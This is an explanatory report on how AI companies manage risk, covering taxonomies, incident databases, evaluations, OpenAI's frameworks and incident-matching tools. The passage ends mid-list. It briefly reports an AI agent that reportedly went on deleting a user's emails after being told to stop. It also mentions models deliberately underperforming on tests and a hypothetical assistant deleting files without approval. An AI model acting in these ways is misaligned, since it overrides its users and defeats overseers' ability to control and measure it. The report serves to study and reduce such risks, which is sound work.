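# How AI companies identify, assess and reduce risk: taxonomies, incident databases, evaluations, red-teaming and RLHF

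## The steps of risk management and the place of each tool

Risk management means identifying the harm an activity could cause, deciding how much of that risk is acceptable, and reducing the rest. The aviation and nuclear power industries have done this for decades. Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, started later and rely mainly on five tools. They find risks using risk taxonomies (organized lists of risk categories) and databases of past incidents. They measure risks through model evaluations (repeatable tests) and red-teaming (a deliberate search for ways in which a model or its safeguards fail). To reduce risks, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that score highly according to a second model, itself trained to predict human preferences.

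Risk management is hardest for frontier models, general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. A single model can write code, discuss symptoms and plan an experiment, so its developer cannot list in advance every way people will use it.

### Two definitions of risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The probability, which risk managers also call likelihood, depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and how well people can avoid or limit the harm.

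Suppose criminals ask a model 200 times a year for help with ransomware attacks on small firms, the model gives working help in 10% of cases, and the firms' defenses fail against 5% of the resulting attacks. On average, one attack a year succeeds (200 × 0.10 × 0.05). If each successful attack costs $2 million, the expected loss is $2 million a year, which is the inherent risk, or the risk before any safeguard. A safeguard that cuts working help from 10% to 1% of requests reduces the expected loss to $200,000 a year, which is the residual risk.

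Multiplying likelihood by severity also hides the difference between frequent, smaller losses and rare, larger ones. A $2 million attack every year and a $2 billion disaster every thousand years have the same expected loss, but few people would treat them alike. A statement of tolerable risk therefore has to cover both likelihood and severity, as ISO/IEC advise.

ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline for organizations of any kind, defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to the accompanying note, reproduced in *Risk*, an entry in the European Union Agency for Railways' online definitions, the effect can be positive as well as negative. A delayed launch or an unexpectedly popular product would count. The wording could still change, because ISO's *Risk management*, a draft third edition, will replace the 2018 text. The comment period on the committee draft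 closed on 1 March 2026, according to ISO.

The definition of risk affects what a company may count as dealing with it. A firm that defines risk in terms of its own objectives can insure itself against a loss or accept it, but neither step protects anyone outside the firm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) therefore keeps the order of steps in ISO 31000 but gives priority to Guide 51 for the content, and counts as mitigation only measures that make harm less likely or less severe.

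### From scope to mitigation

ISO (2018) begins the process with scope, context and criteria. The company states what the system is for, who will use it and whom it could affect. It also considers foreseeable misuse, meaning uses not intended by the supplier that result from predictable human behavior. Before any results come in, it decides how much risk is too much. Many AI companies express that limit as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they require stronger safeguards. The boundary of the system is hard to draw because other firms retrain frontier models and build them into their own products.

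The next step is risk identification. The company looks for hazards and other sources of risk, the events they could lead to, the consequences, and the controls already in place. It enters the findings in a risk register, a running record of each risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that company safety frameworks focus more on what models can do and how they tend to behave than on the tools and access that models receive once in use. The same model poses different risks when it controls a company's servers than when it can only answer questions.

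In risk analysis, the company estimates likelihood and severity. It tries to combine its own tests, outside assessments and data from actual use into an account of how harm would occur. Nuclear engineers do this with diagrams called fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes, and event trees, which trace an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes.

Risk evaluation compares the estimated risk with the criteria set at the start to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The term can be confusing because AI developers also use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model. Those tests supply evidence for risk analysis, which is an earlier step.

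If the risk is not acceptable, the company mitigates it and estimates it again, repeating this until it is. Guide 51 puts designs that remove the hazard or reduce the risk first, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. For frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues arrange mitigations in a similar order, from the training data to the model, then to the system around it (such as filters and monitoring), and finally to the information that developers share with others. RLHF acts on the model. Removing dangerous material from the training data is closer to safe design, but developers do not yet know how reliably it works. The evidence suggests that it can prevent a model from learning complex scientific subjects, but not that it can prevent a model from being toxic.

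Monitoring and recording continue throughout these steps. They let a company compare its predictions with what happened and let others check its reasoning afterward.

### When each step takes place

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large collection, then train it further on examples and human feedback so that it follows instructions and declines some requests. They test it during and after training, and release it, often in stages, to their own staff, selected customers or the public. Setting the scope and criteria and identifying most risks belong before the main training run. Risk analysis belongs during training and before release, and risk evaluation comes before the release decision. Mitigation runs from the choice of data to limits on access, and monitoring continues as long as the model is in use.

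*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues for starting risk management early because some protections, such as securing a model against theft, take a long time to build, and because staff who assess risk well before a launch face less commercial pressure to compromise. Developers can also use scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it, to anticipate which safeguards they will need. They still need to test the finished model.

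Companies also need to decide whether to proceed at several points, not only at the end. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to update their main risk checks at each go/no-go decision on a major stage of development or deployment. Public release is often one of the later decisions. Companies tend to use their most advanced systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on public release.

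### What each tool contributes

| Tool | Step served | Question answered | Output | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taxonomy | Identification | Which kinds of risk should we consider? | A list of categories to check against | How likely or severe each risk is for this model; which risks the list omits |
| Incident database | Identification; monitoring | What has already gone wrong with similar systems? | Records that staff can search and count | How often such events happen in all; harms with no precedent |
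| Model evaluation | Analysis; monitoring | What can the model do, or how does it tend to behave, under test? | A score or a description of behavior | Who will use the ability, how often, and with what damage |
| Red-teaming | Identification; analysis | How can someone make the model or its safeguards fail? | Examples of failures and the methods that caused them | How many failures remain, and how often they will occur in use |
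| RLHF | Mitigation | How can training make harmful answers rarer? | A model with changed behavior | How much risk remains, and whether that is acceptable |

None of these outputs is a risk assessment by itself. Ziosi and colleagues write that evaluations "alone cannot express risk". In the ransomware example, a good evaluation might measure only how often the model gives working help, which is 10% of requests. If criminals made 20,000 requests a year instead of 200, the expected loss would rise from $2 million to $200 million, but the score would stay the same. Better defenses at the target firms would lower the loss, also without changing the score.

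The other tools also have gaps. A taxonomy can look complete when it is not. Incident databases depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most probable or severe ones. Red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and regularly misses failures that surface after release. RLHF changes the risk without measuring it, so the company has to test the model again to learn how much its behavior changed.

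Open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look beyond a list of known risks, is rightly listed twice in the table. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long documents. A user could give such a model knowledge about biological weapons that it did not acquire in training. If an assessor had assumed that the model could help with a weapon only through knowledge from training, the company would have to revise its account of how harm could occur, not just record another failed test.

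Such an account is a risk model, a set of scenarios that lead step by step from a hazard to a specific harm, with an estimate for each step. Ziosi and colleagues describe a recent method for building one. Analysts choose representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, and establish what would happen without AI. They then use benchmark scores and other indicators to estimate how a model changes each step, and combine the estimates statistically. Researchers have applied the method to nine risk models of AI-assisted cyberattack. The evaluation score is one input among several, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the score predicts the real event. When there are few past cases, analysts may have to rely on expert judgment to relate the two.

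### Borrowed techniques and a framework for AI

Older industries already had methods for several of these steps. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) looked for ones that AI companies could adopt. They started from IEC 31010, a standard catalogue of assessment techniques, added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and narrowed a list of more than 100 to ten. They kept only techniques that apply to harm to society as well as to business losses, and preferred those that can handle complex interactions between events.

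Three of the ten tools are used for risk identification: scenario analysis, the fishbone method, and risk typologies and taxonomies. Five are used for risk analysis: causal mapping, the Delphi technique (a procedure for collecting and combining expert forecasts), cross-impact analysis, bow tie analysis and system-theoretic process analysis. The other two, checklists and risk matrices (grids that rank risks by likelihood and consequence), are used for risk evaluation. Koessler and Schuett most strongly recommended taxonomies, the Delphi technique and risk matrices.

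The fishbone method shows the use and limits of such borrowing. A team writes an unwanted event at the head of a diagram, for example "AI system seeks power", and repeatedly asks how it could happen, adding causes and sub-causes as bones. The exercise is quick and helps the team avoid overlooking causes. But it produces straight causal chains, so it handles feedback poorly, such as rival companies each hurrying because the others are. It also cannot show whether a particular model has a particular ability, which requires testing the model. Koessler and Schuett wrote that their ten techniques were "by no means sufficient" and that companies also needed evaluations for dangerous capabilities and propensities.

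Campos and colleagues, most of them at the organization SaferAI, went on to combine the older methods with AI-specific tests. Their framework has four components:

- risk identification, through the literature, open-ended red-teaming and risk modeling;
- risk analysis and evaluation, which turns a stated limit on risk into measurable thresholds;
- risk treatment, which puts safeguards in place and monitors them;
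- risk governance, which settles who owns each risk, who challenges decisions and who audits the process.

The second component contains the main proposal. A company states its risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity over a period of time. It then picks a key risk indicator, such as a test score, and a key control indicator, such as a level of security, and links them with an if-then rule. In the framework's fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, must have security level 3 to keep the yearly chance of economic damage of around $500 million below 1%. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, risk indicator and control indicator) determine the third. If the company cannot reach the required level of control, it must halt development until it can.

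Taxonomies and red-teaming help identify risks, evaluations provide risk indicators, safety training such as RLHF is one way to meet a control threshold, and incidents after release show whether the original estimates were too optimistic. However, Campos and colleagues concede that current practice can hardly quantify how a benchmark score relates to the amount of damage, and without that link the if-then rule depends on judgment.

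A year later, Ziosi and colleagues sorted the remaining problems by the kind of work they call for. Some need scientific or technical consensus, such as how to keep evaluations valid and reproducible as models improve. Others arise because AI practice does not fit, or strains, established risk management, such as how evaluation results should enter a wider risk model. The rest are shortcomings in implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do, such as planning for foreseeable misuse, but do not do it consistently.

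The review by Ziosi and colleagues lists 39 open problems. By a simple count, 18 concern the fit with established risk management, 12 concern implementation, 8 concern a lack of consensus, and one has no label. Five of the eight consensus problems fall under risk analysis, the step that evaluations support. These totals are a rough guide at best, because the review presents its list as illustrative and warns that researchers may have explored the steps with few entries less. Still, more research on tests would not by itself settle most of the list. To solve the 12 implementation problems, companies, regulators and standards bodies would have to carry out what they already broadly accept.

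## Listing the risks with a taxonomy

A company can begin identifying the risks of a new model by going through a published taxonomy and noting which categories apply. Researchers build taxonomies in two main ways, which miss different risks. They derive categories from concepts, such as who causes the harm, or collect them from evidence, such as laws, company policies and past incidents.

### Building from concepts or from evidence

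The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the guide to a large public database called the AI Risk Repository, contains a taxonomy of the first type. It sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each criterion also allows the answer "other". Without "other", there are eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2), and an analyst can try to think of a case for each. For example, "human, intentional, before deployment" could be an employee who plants a hidden flaw in the training data, and "AI, unintentional, after deployment" could be a chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose.

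This exercise can identify harms that have never happened. But a hiring tool that wrongly rejects older applicants is in the same group as the wrong dose, and the grid doesn't show which deserves more attention. Analysts can also overlook any distinction that the three questions leave out, such as whether harm comes suddenly or builds up over years.

Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead built the taxonomy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* using eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 company policies from nine AI developers. They read every line, extracted each risk, and merged different wordings of the same one. For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for Gemma, a family of downloadable models, prohibited the unlicensed practice of any profession.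 Zeng and colleagues treated legal, medical and financial advice as risks common to both policies, and listed accounting and government services separately because only Google named them. They placed all of these under "advice in heavily regulated industries", then grouped that with similar categories at two higher levels. The taxonomy has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories from top to bottom.

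Because every category comes from a document, a company can see where its own policy differs from others. No company policy in the study covered the disempowerment of workers, such as through undue surveillance, although a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, named it as a concern. The detailed categories also show differences between policies that prohibit the same general risk. Every company prohibited harassment, but AIR 2024 divides harassment into 11 forms, and no company's policy covered more than six.

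However, a list built from documents cannot include a risk that nobody has written down, and it reflects the aims of the people who wrote those documents. Some Chinese policies prohibit "damaging state interests", which Zeng and colleagues associate with censorship. Covering more categories is therefore not always better. Zeng and colleagues also left out the policies in which companies set capability thresholds for severe risks, because they wanted to compare legal prohibitions on use. As a result, AIR 2024 is a better guide to what users might do with a model than to what a model might do on its own. Only 6 of the 13 sets of company policies explicitly discussed unsafe autonomous operation of systems.

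Incidents are another source of evidence, and incident databases use taxonomies to label their records. A list of risks built only from incidents would leave out harms that have not yet occurred.

### What the counts mean

The number of categories is a poor measure of how much a taxonomy covers. In AIR 2024, 132 of the 314 categories (42%) come from combining one list with another. For discrimination, Zeng and colleagues paired each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and disability. That produced 60 categories, which implies three activities. Adding one more characteristic would add three categories, even if nobody had found a new way for a model to cause harm.

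The MIT repository is larger because it collects other people's lists. According to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, the researchers first retrieved more than 17,000 records, found 43 classification frameworks among them, and extracted over 700 risks. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by March 2026. *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) describes a single update that added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. Frameworks often use different words for the same concern, so the repository contains fewer than 1,725 distinct risks. It sorts the entries into seven domains and 24 subdomains, which are easier to work through than the full list.

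Earlier lists and official ones are much shorter. In 2021 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the first risk taxonomies for language models, with 21 risks in six areas. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed 12 risks in NIST AI 600-1, its risk management profile for generative AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that the NIST profile treats human behavior and how people interact with AI as important sources of risk.

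A small team could discuss all 12 NIST categories in a day. AIR 2024 is more useful for comparing the wording of policies, and the MIT repository for checking whether a company has missed a risk that others have described.

### Cutting a long list to a short one

No company can study hundreds of risks in equal depth before each release. If a proper assessment of one category took an expert two weeks, assessing all 314 categories in AIR 2024 would take one expert 628 weeks, or about 12 years. In the same time, the expert could spend more than 200 weeks on each of three categories.

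OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy on severe risks, explains how the company chooses which risks to prioritize. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It gives the closest attention to capabilities it calls Tracked Categories, testing models for them before deployment and preparing safeguards. A capability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets five criteria.

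The table applies the criteria to two scenarios. In one, a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. In the other, a political group uses a model to sway a national election through millions of personal conversations. The judgments in the last two columns are illustrations, not OpenAI's findings.

| Criterion | What it requires | Biological weapon | Swayed election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from frontier AI to severe harm | Yes: the novice gets expert help, then makes and releases a known pathogen | Uncertain: votes may shift, but the path to mass death or vast losses is long |
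| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Largely: tests can cover the knowledge and laboratory skills needed | Partly: tests can detect changed opinions, but not a changed election result |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that reaches OpenAI's definition of severe harm | Yes | Doubtful: the definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage |
| Net new | An outcome out of reach at that scale or cost, or for that actor, without frontier AI (for example, with the tools of 2021) | Yes, for a novice | Probably: so many personal conversations would have cost too much |
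| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Yes | Disputed |

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It no longer tracks persuasion.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had four tracked categories, including persuasion, which had its own scale from low to critical, as Andrew Maynard recounts in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

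OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) could find only one technical explanation, that persuasion failed the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted that a company has less need to prepare for a harm if society can deal with it after it starts. But he argued that persuasion might be impossible to reverse, because the people persuaded would not want to reverse it.

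The severity criterion may be a better explanation. OpenAI also has a second tier, called Research Categories, for capabilities that fail the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. If persuasion had failed only because its effects were slow or hard to test, OpenAI could have moved it there. Instead, OpenAI left it out of both tiers and referred to the definition of severe harm in its note on the decision. It also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as standards for showing where digital content came from.

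### Risks that are hard to measure

Mowshowitz also objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. A risk can be real before anyone has a good test for it, as with nuclear weapons. In the same revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into the Research Categories. It cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, but also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The second reason concerns what OpenAI can find out and does not make an attack less likely or less deadly.

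There is still a good argument for requiring measurement. A capability threshold works only if someone can observe that a model has crossed it. A company's promise to strengthen safeguards once a model became "dangerously persuasive" would have little effect if the company couldn't tell when that had happened.

The Research Categories partly address the objection. OpenAI commits to developing scenarios of harm and better tests for these capabilities, and it may track the capabilities later. It also lists possible responses for each. For example, if a model deliberately underperforms in tests, OpenAI can assume a conservative upper limit for its true ability. But the framework sets no deadline for this work, so a capability could remain a research topic while models improve.

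Some harms may never suit this approach. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability-based criteria work poorly for risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. A company could base its response to these risks on expert judgment, complaints or evidence of misuse instead of a test score. The "measurable" criterion is therefore a reasonable way to decide which risks get capability thresholds, but not which risks to manage at all.

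### Manipulation returns under the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers four groups of risks: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, is one of the risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

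The new document also sets a lower threshold for severity. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm and sets risk tiers for three of the four groups, but it calls its approach to the fourth, manipulation, "exploratory" and gives no tiers. It argues that monitoring for manipulation after release may work better than testing before it, since many of the risks come from how people use a model.

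Maynard uses this history to argue that AI companies create "orphan risks", which receive less attention than their importance to society may warrant. He compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. In his account, four things determine whether a risk stays in a company's self-written framework: whether the company can measure it, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much of a competitive disadvantage managing it would create. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects and those regulators select the "safety differential".

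Maynard argues that the difference between April 2025 and May 2026 was that regulators had begun to influence the list. He sees little evidence that manipulation had suddenly become more likely. He acknowledges that OpenAI's measures against persuasion were real in the meantime, but objects that they were discretionary, with no published thresholds, no responses promised in advance, and no public record of how they changed.

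The comparison relies on published documents, so it cannot show how much work each company did internally. It is also a preprint. Maynard produced a draft with Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, one of the four companies he studied, and then rewrote it. The dates and contents of OpenAI's documents support his account of persuasion but do not establish why OpenAI made each choice.

OpenAI argues that a narrow framework with a high bar for inclusion gives the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, while its other safety measures deal with lesser harms. This argument is serious because a team with hundreds of priorities could spend months on offensive language and too little time on biological weapons.

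A company's definition of severe harm partly determines which risks it will treat as serious, before it assesses any of them. If the definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic losses, damage to an election will look small however many people a model deceives. Maynard proposes treating risk as a threat to value, which would cover more kinds of loss. A company could also keep its short list of thresholds, record the remaining risks elsewhere and explain why it handles each one differently.

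### The risk register

That record usually goes in a risk register. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, a companion database of 831 mitigations, gives registers as an example of risk management controls. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a register should record the risks, the scope and assumptions behind each search for them, the methods used, and the changes between versions. Outsiders can then trace a decision back to the information the company had at the time.

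An entry for manipulation might contain the following:

- Scenario: a political group uses the model to hold personal conversations with two million voters and discourage them from voting.
- Scope: the company's own chatbot and paid developer access, but not copies of the model that others have retrained.
- How staff found it: the AIR 2024 category "deterring democratic participation", followed by a workshop with election officials.
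- Controls: a ban on political campaigning, and monitoring for groups of accounts that act together.
- Decision: no capability threshold for now, because no available test predicts an effect on turnout.
- Reasons to reconsider: a validated test, or two confirmed campaigns within 12 months.
- Owner and next review: the head of misuse investigations, 1 March 2027.

The risk in this example has no threshold, but someone is responsible for it, and new evidence can change the decision.

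### Searching beyond the list

A register based only on published taxonomies will contain only risks that someone else has thought of. Older industries use structured brainstorming to find other risks. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes each feature of a system and asks what would happen if it departed from the design, using prompts such as "no", "more" and "less". For an AI coding assistant, "more access" could mean it receives a password for live customer data when it needs only test data. "No approval" could mean it deletes files without asking. "Less monitoring" could mean the company's logs cover the assistant's messages but not the commands it runs.

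The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) also uses prompts, but they are broader questions, such as "What if the assistant does this too late?" Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. The team asks how and why each part could fail, what the effects would be, and which controls would limit the damage.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that these methods are hard to apply to AI systems because engineers developed them for systems with clear boundaries and predictable behavior. A coding assistant, for example, may connect to software its developer has never seen. In one recent adaptation, analysts therefore start with aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of a field and what its surroundings allow it to do, and trace how each could lead to harm.

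### Signs of a bad list

Taxonomies often have overlapping categories. At least five of the 24 subdomains in the MIT repository mention manipulation, including those on influence at scale, fraud and dangerous capabilities. Researchers can tolerate this overlap because they mainly want to find and sort information, but in a company, two teams may each assume that the other is handling the risk. A company can check for overlap by having two employees separately sort the same 20 scenarios. If they disagree on eight, the categories need clearer boundaries.

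Another sign is a category that disappears without a documented reason, which readers can spot by comparing the new version of a list with the previous one. OpenAI explained in 2025 where it would handle persuasion, but it did not give the specific criterion, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would bring the category back.

A list of risks also needs someone responsible for each risk and dates for review. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, several senior staff and its Safety Advisory Group may propose changes, but nobody has to, so this is weaker than making someone responsible for a particular risk. The framework is more definite about timing. OpenAI must assess it at least once every 12 months and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

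The *Preparedness Framework* sets no such date for its Tracked Categories, which OpenAI reviews "periodically" or when it learns significant new information. In August 2026, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra, a model in development, came close to the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold.

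## Learning from databases of past incidents

In the example register entry for manipulation, two confirmed campaigns within 12 months were a reason to reconsider the risk. To apply a rule like that, a company has to know what has gone wrong with AI systems, including its competitors'. Incident databases are a good source of examples but a poor guide to how often AI systems fail, because most of their records come from the news.

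### How a report becomes a record

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in late 2018, at first as a spreadsheet. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that aviation and nuclear power companies learn from systematic records of their failures, while AI companies had no shared record and repeated the same mistakes. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) mentions another model for the database, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, which gives each known software flaw a standard identifier so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

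Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database. Human editors decide whether it describes a harm or near harm involving an AI system, then check whether the database already covers the event. A neural network helps by finding the existing incident closest in meaning to the new text (AI Incident Database). The editors give a new event its own incident ID and add reports of a known event to its existing ID. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, just over four reports per incident, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). By May 2026 it had 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, in the title of the talk *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

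People and software then label the incidents. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* contains three:

- CSETv1, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, covers the harm and the sector in which the system was in use.
- Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) covers the system's goal, its technology and the technical failure.
- The MIT taxonomy applies the AI Risk Repository's domains and its questions about cause, intent and timing.

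Incident 1567, for example, concerns a delivery robot that reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. An analyst might label the harm as property damage, the sector as transport, and the technical failure as an error in object detection. Under the MIT taxonomy, the analyst would list the entity that caused the harm as an AI system, the intent as unintentional, and the timing as after deployment.

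Few news reports explain a failure so clearly. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) point out in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* that many reports also describe what went wrong but not what the system was for. They recall that labeling systems' goals by hand was "time consuming and speculative".

### Three databases compared

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news reports from around the world. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to relabel the records in the AI Incident Database.

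| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports from the public and from editors' own searches | News articles supplied by Event Registry | The AI Incident Database |
| What qualifies | Harm or near harm, as judged by human editors | Harm, or a hazard that could lead to harm | Whatever the AI Incident Database accepts |
| Size | Incident IDs up to 1618 at the end of July 2026 | About 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | No incidents of its own |

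The OECD monitor has about 11 times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, partly because it has a broader rule for what to include. In September 2026, the monitor's entries included a warning by China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats, which was not a case of an AI system hurting anyone.

Duplicates also add to the total. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 85 matching entries for 2024 and 2025, but only four individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories about chatbot behavior. A company looking for unfamiliar kinds of failure may still prefer the larger source, but its staff will have to read the entries before counting them.

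The MIT tracker adds ratings of severity, among other labels. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts independently rated 10 incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final, jointly settled ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, which is a low standard.

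The models did worse on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, so the researchers rewrote the instructions. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, then reached the human level on all five sets of labels. However, the researchers had used the same 10 incidents to improve and test the instructions. They plan a larger study with separate incidents. Until then, a company should read the original reports before relying on a severity rating.

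### One incident, three uses

Incident 1542 concerns OpenClaw, an AI agent (software that acts on a user's behalf). In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta AI, despite her commands to stop. Suppose another company is about to release its own email agent.

The company can first add "the agent continues a destructive action after the user tells it to stop" to its risk register. The register may already include "the agent deletes data without permission", but the obvious control for that risk is to let the user object. In Yue's case the user did object, and this reportedly didn't stop the agent.

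The company can then turn the incident into a test. Engineers fill a mailbox with 1,000 invented messages and ask the agent to clear out the old ones. After the twentieth deletion, they send a stop command and count how many more messages disappear. They repeat the test 200 times with different wordings, in short and long sessions. They also do some runs without a stop command to confirm that the agent would otherwise have kept deleting. If the agent ignores the command in 6 of the 200 runs, the failure rate under these conditions is 3%.

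Finally, the company can check whether its safeguards would have prevented the incident by switching on each one in turn and repeating the test. Training the model to obey the command might help if the agent received it and carried on, but not if the command never reached the model. A button that cuts off the agent's access to the mailbox could work in both cases, if the user reaches it in time. A rule in the mail software that requires approval for every bulk deletion would not depend on the user's speed. Keeping deleted messages for 30 days would not stop the agent, but it would make the harm reversible.

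The same exercise could mislead a company that copied the incident too closely. An agent that passes the email test might still ignore a stop command while transferring money or deleting files, so the engineers should vary the task as well as the wording.

### Finding the incidents that matter

A company needs a way to find the relevant incidents among more than 1,600. Kornilova and colleagues explain that searching by the name of the model or its maker is unreliable. Such a search returns many incidents that involve a popular model but are unrelated to the company's product, and it can miss instructive failures of similar products built on other models.

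Kornilova and colleagues describe a method from Trustible, an AI governance company that sponsors the database. A language model writes a short statement of what each system in an incident was meant to do, as if the system had not yet been released. It writes a similar statement for each way a company uses AI, and software finds the closest pairs. A company that uses one coding assistant can then find an incident in which a different assistant produced unlicensed code. However, the summaries may be wrong, and Kornilova and colleagues warn that finding no match does not mean there is no risk.

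*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tested a more elaborate method on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, another public collection of incidents and controversies, and 10,443 AI products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, described each incident and product using eight features, such as type of technology, field of use and intended users. It also rated 50,000 pairs of products and incidents for relevance. Tang and colleagues then trained a ranking model to predict those ratings from shared features and similar wording.

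GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared RiskLens's recommendations with those of a simpler system that used only similar wording. For Selzy, an email marketing tool, the simpler system recommended an incident in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge, while RiskLens recommended one in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. GPT-4o preferred RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%), and in 128 of 150 (85.3%) on products added over the following 20 months.

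Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with AI experience, mainly graduate students and researchers, to assess a product's risks with RiskLens. The participants wanted RiskLens to account for vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and local law, among other things. Tang and colleagues added 13 features in response, and the new version won 224 of 245 comparisons (91.4%) against the simpler system.

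These percentages probably overstate how useful RiskLens is. GPT-4o supplied the training ratings and judged the results, so the ranking model had learned to predict the judge's preferences. As a check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the comparisons and a second verified the choices, which matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases. That is some reassurance, although neither researcher was independent of the project. The judging criteria also changed along with the features, so the rise from 86.2% to 91.4% does not show how much the new features helped.

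Participants rated their risk plans higher after using RiskLens, but the study had no control group, so they might have improved their plans simply by working on them a second time. The study also did not test whether the recommended incidents predicted real failures, which would matter most to a company.

### What organizations did after an incident

Incident reports also describe how people responded. For *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract the actions people took in response, and found at least one action in 6,893 of the articles. They then compared these actions with the MIT AI Risk Initiative's taxonomy of mitigations, which comes from published frameworks.

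Many actions did not fit, so Popchanovska and colleagues added four categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a feature;
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits and fines;
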